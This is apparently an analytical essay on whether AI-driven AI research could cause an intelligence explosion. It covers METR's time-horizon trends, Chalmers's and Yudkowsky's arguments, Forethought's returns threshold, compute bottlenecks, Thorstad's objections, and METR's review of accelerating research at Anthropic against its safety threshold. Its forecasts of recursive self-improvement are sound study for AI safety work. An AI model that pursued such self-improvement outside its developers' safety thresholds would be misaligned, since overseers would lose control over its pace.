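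METR added much longer tasks for the November update. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks may not follow the same relationship between human time and difficulty as shorter ones.

### From tests to work

The first METR study used self-contained tasks with answers that a computer can score. Many readers treated it as a forecast that AI able to replace most remote workers would arrive within five years, but Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected that the study provides little evidence about such AI. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing about whether AI will replace people from tasks like these and a small, biased sample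 of human workers. That goes too far, since a measure can miss much of a job and still show real progress on part of it. But METR itself says that the models it tested do worse on messier tasks.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (November 2026) reported that METR had also tested models' judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the proposed tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

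AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from March to October 2026 the success rate of the company's AI agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. If success falls with task length along the kind of curve METR uses, the task length at which the agents succeed half the time rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling about every five months. This growth is rapid, but that length is still far below the work week found on METR's tests.

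The 80 percent horizon may be growing much more slowly. The same curves, extended well beyond the data, put it at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Naam reaches a similar conclusion from more detailed figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. After adjusting for unclear or impossible tasks, Naam puts OpenAI's 80 percent horizon at about 16 minutes and Google's at about nine. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

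Naam acknowledges that exponential growth can quickly close such gaps. Even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings, which would take two years at 3.6 months each. This reasoning, which Kurzweil also applies to the brain, works only if performance at work doubles as fast as performance on tests. Naam finds that the gap has been growing instead. A defender of METR's trend could answer that researchers give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Measuring a fixed set of real research tasks over several years would settle this, but nobody has done so yet.

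### Which curve leads to 2027?

In METR's first study, an exponential fitted the time horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also rejects a logistic curve, because it has seen no sign of slowing and because small changes in the early data give very different ceilings. This sensitivity is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that the ceiling is far away.

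The doubling time has since shortened, which makes faster-than-exponential growth look more plausible, but growth could also have switched once from one exponential to a faster one. The latest figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is within the confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023, so it doesn't show that the doubling time is still shrinking.

The table starts each path at 40 hours in November 2026. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's trend in a similar way, counts a work year as 2,000 hours. The faster exponential and the superexponential path both start with a doubling time of 3.6 months. On the superexponential path, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The logistic path also doubles every 3.6 months while it is far below its ceiling of 400 hours.

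| Path | Horizon at the end of 2027 | Reaches a work year |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 7 months | 150 hours | early 2030 |
| Exponential, 3.6 months | 520 hours | mid-2028 |
| Superexponential | 840 hours | spring 2028 |
| Logistic | 240 hours | never |

The two fastest paths, one superexponential and one exponential, reach a work year only about four months apart. But the superexponential path becomes infinite in November 2029, when the exponential path is at about 20 work years.

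*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, followed a very steep path. According to Naam, its curve had AI completing tasks several months long by late 2026 and more than a year long by the end of 2027. METR's result of about a week, even at 50 percent success, is well below that. It is also below where any path in the table would need to be by now to match the scenario.

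Other forecasts have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that the 50 percent horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but METR put GPT-5, released that month, at about two hours and 17 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster describes the opposite mistake. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and the forecaster guessed 24, with 40 as a high estimate. By November, the best models were at about 40. Extrapolation gave roughly the right scale in both cases but could not show when the pace would change.

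*The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 after all. He changed his forecast after METR's study of research speed at Anthropic. Most people who worry about AI risks expect them to be a few years away. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that superintelligence able to automate AI research arrives in 2027 somewhat below half, and warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can move the dates dramatically.

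Past task lengths alone can't show whether the doubling time will keep shrinking. A forecaster who expects it to keep shrinking needs to propose a cause, usually that AI has begun to do the research that improves AI.

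## Could AI research done by AI cause the transition?

AI research done by AI could cause the transition if AI can do the research and each improvement leads to the next quickly enough to keep the process going. Arguing for this requires evidence for each condition, but not a long growth curve. I. J. Good assumed both conditions when he described an intelligence explosion. Later writers have stated them precisely enough to test, and by 2026 researchers had begun to estimate how much AI contributes to its own development.

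### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's idea into a formal argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). It has three premises:

1. There will be AI that is at least as intelligent as humans.
2. If there is such AI, there will soon afterwards be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon afterwards be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

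If all three premises are true, there will be AI++. Each premise assumes that nothing prevents progress, such as a disaster or a decision to stop building more intelligent machines. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, so his conclusion is compatible with a slow transition.

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody can improve that method enough to produce superhuman intelligence. Chalmers expects AI to come from a method that engineers can keep improving.

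For the third premise, Chalmers argues that a machine more intelligent than its designers can design a machine more intelligent than itself, and so on. The argument requires what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence doubles in about seven generations and grows a thousandfold in 73. He also considers that the gains might halve each time, as in Walsh's example, so that intelligence levels off.

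His only brief evidence for the thesis is that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems to have determined whether they could design a computer or nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design intelligent machines. Both objections are sound. The example shows that design ability can matter a great deal, but not that the gains would continue over dozens of generations.

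### What does an AI get back?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked how much intelligence an AI would gain by investing its intelligence in improving itself, and whether that return would rise or fall as the process continued. The proportionality thesis assumes an answer to this question.

Suppose each improvement enables the AI to find k more improvements of the same size. If k is 0.5, one improvement leads to a total of two. If k is 0.9, it leads to a total of ten, and if k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. An AI with k below 1 could therefore improve itself for a long time, and gain a lot, without causing an intelligence explosion.

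Yudkowsky looked for evidence in human evolution. Natural selection does not get better at designing brains as brains improve, yet it roughly tripled the size of our ancestors' brains within a few million years. He argued that evolution would have slowed greatly if each improvement in intelligence had been drastically harder to find than the last. This is some evidence against very steep diminishing returns below the human level, but it is weak evidence about returns above it. It is also hard to tell how much of human ability comes from better brains, because people went from stone tools to spacecraft mostly by accumulating knowledge, and their brains hardly changed late in that period.

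He proposed that people on each side write down the curve of returns they believed in and say which historical facts would rule it out. He did not estimate k.

### The returns threshold

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, poses a version of this question that researchers can try to answer with data: if AI did all the research on AI software while the number of chips stayed the same, would progress accelerate? Software here means everything except the chips, including training methods and data. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress accelerates if each doubling of research input yields more than one doubling of software efficiency.

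To see why, count all the research done so far as the input, and let q be the number of times efficiency doubles when that total doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/q) times as much research as the one before. But as in Yudkowsky's series of ever faster AI researchers, the researchers are now twice as productive, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/q) ÷ 2

If q is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last and takes 0.89 times as long. If q is 0.8, it needs 2.38 times as much research and takes 1.19 times as long. If q is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. In the general growth equation, the exponent φ equals 2 − 1/q, so φ is above 1 whenever q is above 1.

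The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Returns (q) | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 months | 12 months | 29 months | 12.3 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |

With q at 1.2, efficiency would become infinite after about four years and seven months, the sum of all the doubling times. Delays would interfere well before then. Davidson and colleagues say that developers need about three months to train a leading new model, and the seventh doubling on this path takes only three months. Later doublings would have to come from faster training or from changes that don't require a new model, such as fine-tuning an existing one.

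Current estimates of q fall on both sides of the threshold. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI study that found 0.8 to 3.5 doublings of output per doubling of input in several areas of AI. They also cite Davidson and Houlden, who considered kinds of progress besides efficiency and estimated 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In the example above, a q of 3.6 leads to an infinity in about 15 months, while with a q of 0.4 the fourth doubling alone takes more than 11 years.

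### Three types of intelligence explosion

AI could improve hardware as well as software. Davidson and colleagues describe a second feedback loop in which AI designs better chips, and a third in which AI and robots build and run more chip factories. These loops could produce three types of intelligence explosion, driven by software alone, by software and chip design, or by all three loops.

| Type | What AI improves | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates |
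|---|---|---|---|
| Software | software | about three months, to train a new model | about 50% |
| AI-technology | software and chip design | many months, to change factories and make enough new chips | about 75% |
| Full-stack | software, chip design and chip production | years, to build new factories | about 90% |

The percentages apply only if AI has taken over the work in question and people do not hold it back, for example through regulation or conflict. They are judgements based on rough data. For chips, the historical record suggests that doubling research inputs led to about five doublings of computing per dollar. Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling of transistor density needed about 1.14 times as much research as the last, which gives a similar figure, a q of about 5.3. Davidson and colleagues expect a lower figure for AI that does only the thinking, since chip research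 also needs laboratories and equipment, but still think it would probably be above 1.

In the full-stack type, if robots can build every kind of machine needed to make robots and chips, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build. Any improvement in the robots' design would then push the returns above 1, unless raw materials became scarce. Even a strong feedback loop could be slow because factories take years to build, so an explosion of this type would look more like very rapid industrial growth than a machine rewriting itself overnight.

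Davidson and colleagues also estimate how far each loop could go before it hit physical limits. They measure this in effective compute, which counts better software as additional computing power. Better software could multiply effective compute by about ten trillion, and better chip technology by another million. Expanding chip production could multiply it by another 100,000, or by far more if industry captured the sun's energy in space.

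In recent years, each advance in AI comparable to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has taken a thousandfold increase in effective compute, so a ten-trillion-fold increase is worth only about four such steps. Their spacing depends on where q falls relative to the returns threshold. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so with q at 1.2, and ignoring training delays, the first step takes about three years, the second one year, the third less than four months and the fourth about five weeks. With q at 1, each step takes five years. With q at 0.8, the first takes 12 years and the second about 70.

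### Does computing limit the process?

AI systems that do research need chips to run their experiments as well as to think. If the number of chips is fixed, a laboratory with a hundred times as many AI researchers may just accumulate more untested ideas.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this limit in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing, the same measure Nordhaus applied to the whole economy. If the elasticity is above 1, plentiful researchers can make up for scarce computing. If it is below 1, the shortage of computing eventually stops their progress.

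Two versions of the model gave opposite results. In the first, which used all the computing available for research, the elasticity was well above 1. The second used the number of experiments a company could run on AI models close to the size of the best ones. That number had risen much more slowly than computing power because the best models had grown so quickly. In this version the elasticity was close to zero, which would prevent a software explosion.

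Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt that lies between these results, with an elasticity of exactly 1:

pace of software progress = labor^0.55 × computing^0.45

If AI multiplied research labor a hundredfold and computing stayed the same, software would progress about 13 times as fast. With the same starting weights and an elasticity of 0.5, it would progress only 2.2 times as fast, and even unlimited labor would barely increase that. Data from four companies can't settle which estimate is closer, especially since none of them had ever employed a hundred times more researchers than its computers could support.

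### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI could reach human intelligence, but he gives five reasons to doubt that its intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to produce a singularity.

Thorstad first argues that a long period of exponential or hyperbolic growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. One of his targets is a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Bostrom's model does need very strong evidence, but other versions of the prediction claim much less. Thorstad calculates that intelligence would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold if it doubled every two years. He thinks this is too slow for an explosion, but it fits easily within the decades that Chalmers allows. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of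 accelerating progress from software alone at only about one half.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. He also cites the 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research. He says AIs doing research would face the same problem, because it comes from the subject rather than from who studies it.

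A defender can accept all of this, because q already takes it into account. Chip research became much harder and still had returns of about five, far above the threshold. It slowed down because better chips did not automatically supply more researchers, as better AI software would. Thorstad's argument is stronger against the assumption that q stays constant. The estimates of q describe past research, so applying today's value to the next forty doublings is also an extrapolation. He is right that research many orders of magnitude beyond present knowledge might be harder in a way that no past record shows.

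His third objection is that bottlenecks would limit the speed-up. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth cannot speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Mining, building factories and generating electricity are all hard to speed up. Defenders can answer that researchers would reorganise their work to use less of whatever is slow, and that a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year. But a fixed limit on speed would rule out the runaway version, in which each doubling is faster than the last. Whitfill and Wu's conflicting results do not settle whether this objection is right.

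The fourth objection is that there are physical limits. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that their energy use and the cost of factories have become serious obstacles. The reply is that the effect of the limits depends on how far away they are. If software can improve ten-trillion-fold, it has room for about 43 doublings, and such a distant limit would not prevent a dramatic transition. This estimate is very uncertain, and returns would probably fall as software approached the limit.

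Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a 2022 study by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became more intelligent by the same factor.

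This is a good objection to reading intelligence off a chart of computing power. It has less force against the returns threshold, which doesn't require a scale of intelligence. Efficiency doubles when the same chips can run twice as many equally good researchers, who together can do twice as much work. Davidson and colleagues also account for the slow conversion in their definition of acceleration, which is based on whether successive thousandfold increases in effective compute come faster. The remaining objection is that a million competent researchers may not be able to do what one far more intelligent researcher could.

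### METR's study of Anthropic

The mechanism became easier to study in 2026, when AI was already doing a substantial part of the research at leading companies. From August to October, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed results from unreleased models, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

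METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measurement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that an index of the models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration in October 2026 was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

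Lorica reports that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how researchers analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also advises caution, because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. However, automating more of the research could raise the pace above METR's estimate.

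METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. AI contributed mostly by assisting human researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

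Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and say where they depended on missing evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others a road map. That concern is reasonable, but the removed material includes much of what readers would need to judge the mechanism, which leaves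 them with the measured acceleration and METR's opinion about its cause.

### What AI adds to the rate

A trend line alone cannot show what caused AI progress to speed up. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures. But within the same few months, developers had also given models more computing power for each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The trend would have looked the same whether or not AI had helped with the research.

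METR asked how fast progress would have been without AI's help. If its figures are right and the causes' effects are additive, Anthropic's pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate, instead of 2 times. This comparison describes what would change without one of the causes, which is the kind of answer Woodward requires of an explanation. It also bears on Kurzweil's view that intelligent machines will keep technology on its existing course, because the pace would have stayed the same if AI's help had only made up for harder problems.

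The effect of removing one cause is hard to estimate because causes affect one another. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more computing for experiments, which is separate from the computing used to train the final model. After allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent. In Greenblatt's formula, if labor and computing grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55 percent of the resulting speed-up. Applying that proportion to METR's 80 percent gives AI a 44 percent share.

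Whether AI should get credit for the additional computing depends on the comparison. If Anthropic had lost its AI assistants but kept its chips, Tadepalli's lower figure would better estimate the loss. If it had never had the assistants, it might not have bought so many chips for research, and METR's higher figure could be closer. The difference matters for predictions because the part of the gain that depends on computing can continue only as long as the company can keep buying chips.

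The most direct way to measure how much AI helps programmers is to decide at random, for each task, whether they may use it. METR has run experiments like this, but AI has become so useful that they no longer work well. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that 30 to 50 percent of developers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and probably underestimated the benefit.

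Other measures are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. In informal polls, Anthropic staff gave estimates as high as twelvefold, according to Infobae, but METR treated these as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and a person who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

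### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that the company must take further safety measures if it observes or expects progress at twice the reference pace. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

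*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall pace of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which said that the model had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this.

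METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time.

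Even if METR is right, doubling the pace of progress once would not by itself start an explosion. If AI doubled the speed of research and that speedup then stayed constant, each doubling of capability would take half as long, and growth would continue at a faster but steady exponential rate. An explosion requires AI's contribution to keep growing as the models improve, by enough to outpace the increasing difficulty of the research. METR saw a significant risk of this because it found no major bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months. METR had little confidence in that assessment, which it changed several times during the study as it received more detailed information. To find out whether the feedback is strengthening, it would have to repeat the study with later models and separate AI's contribution from that of additional chips.
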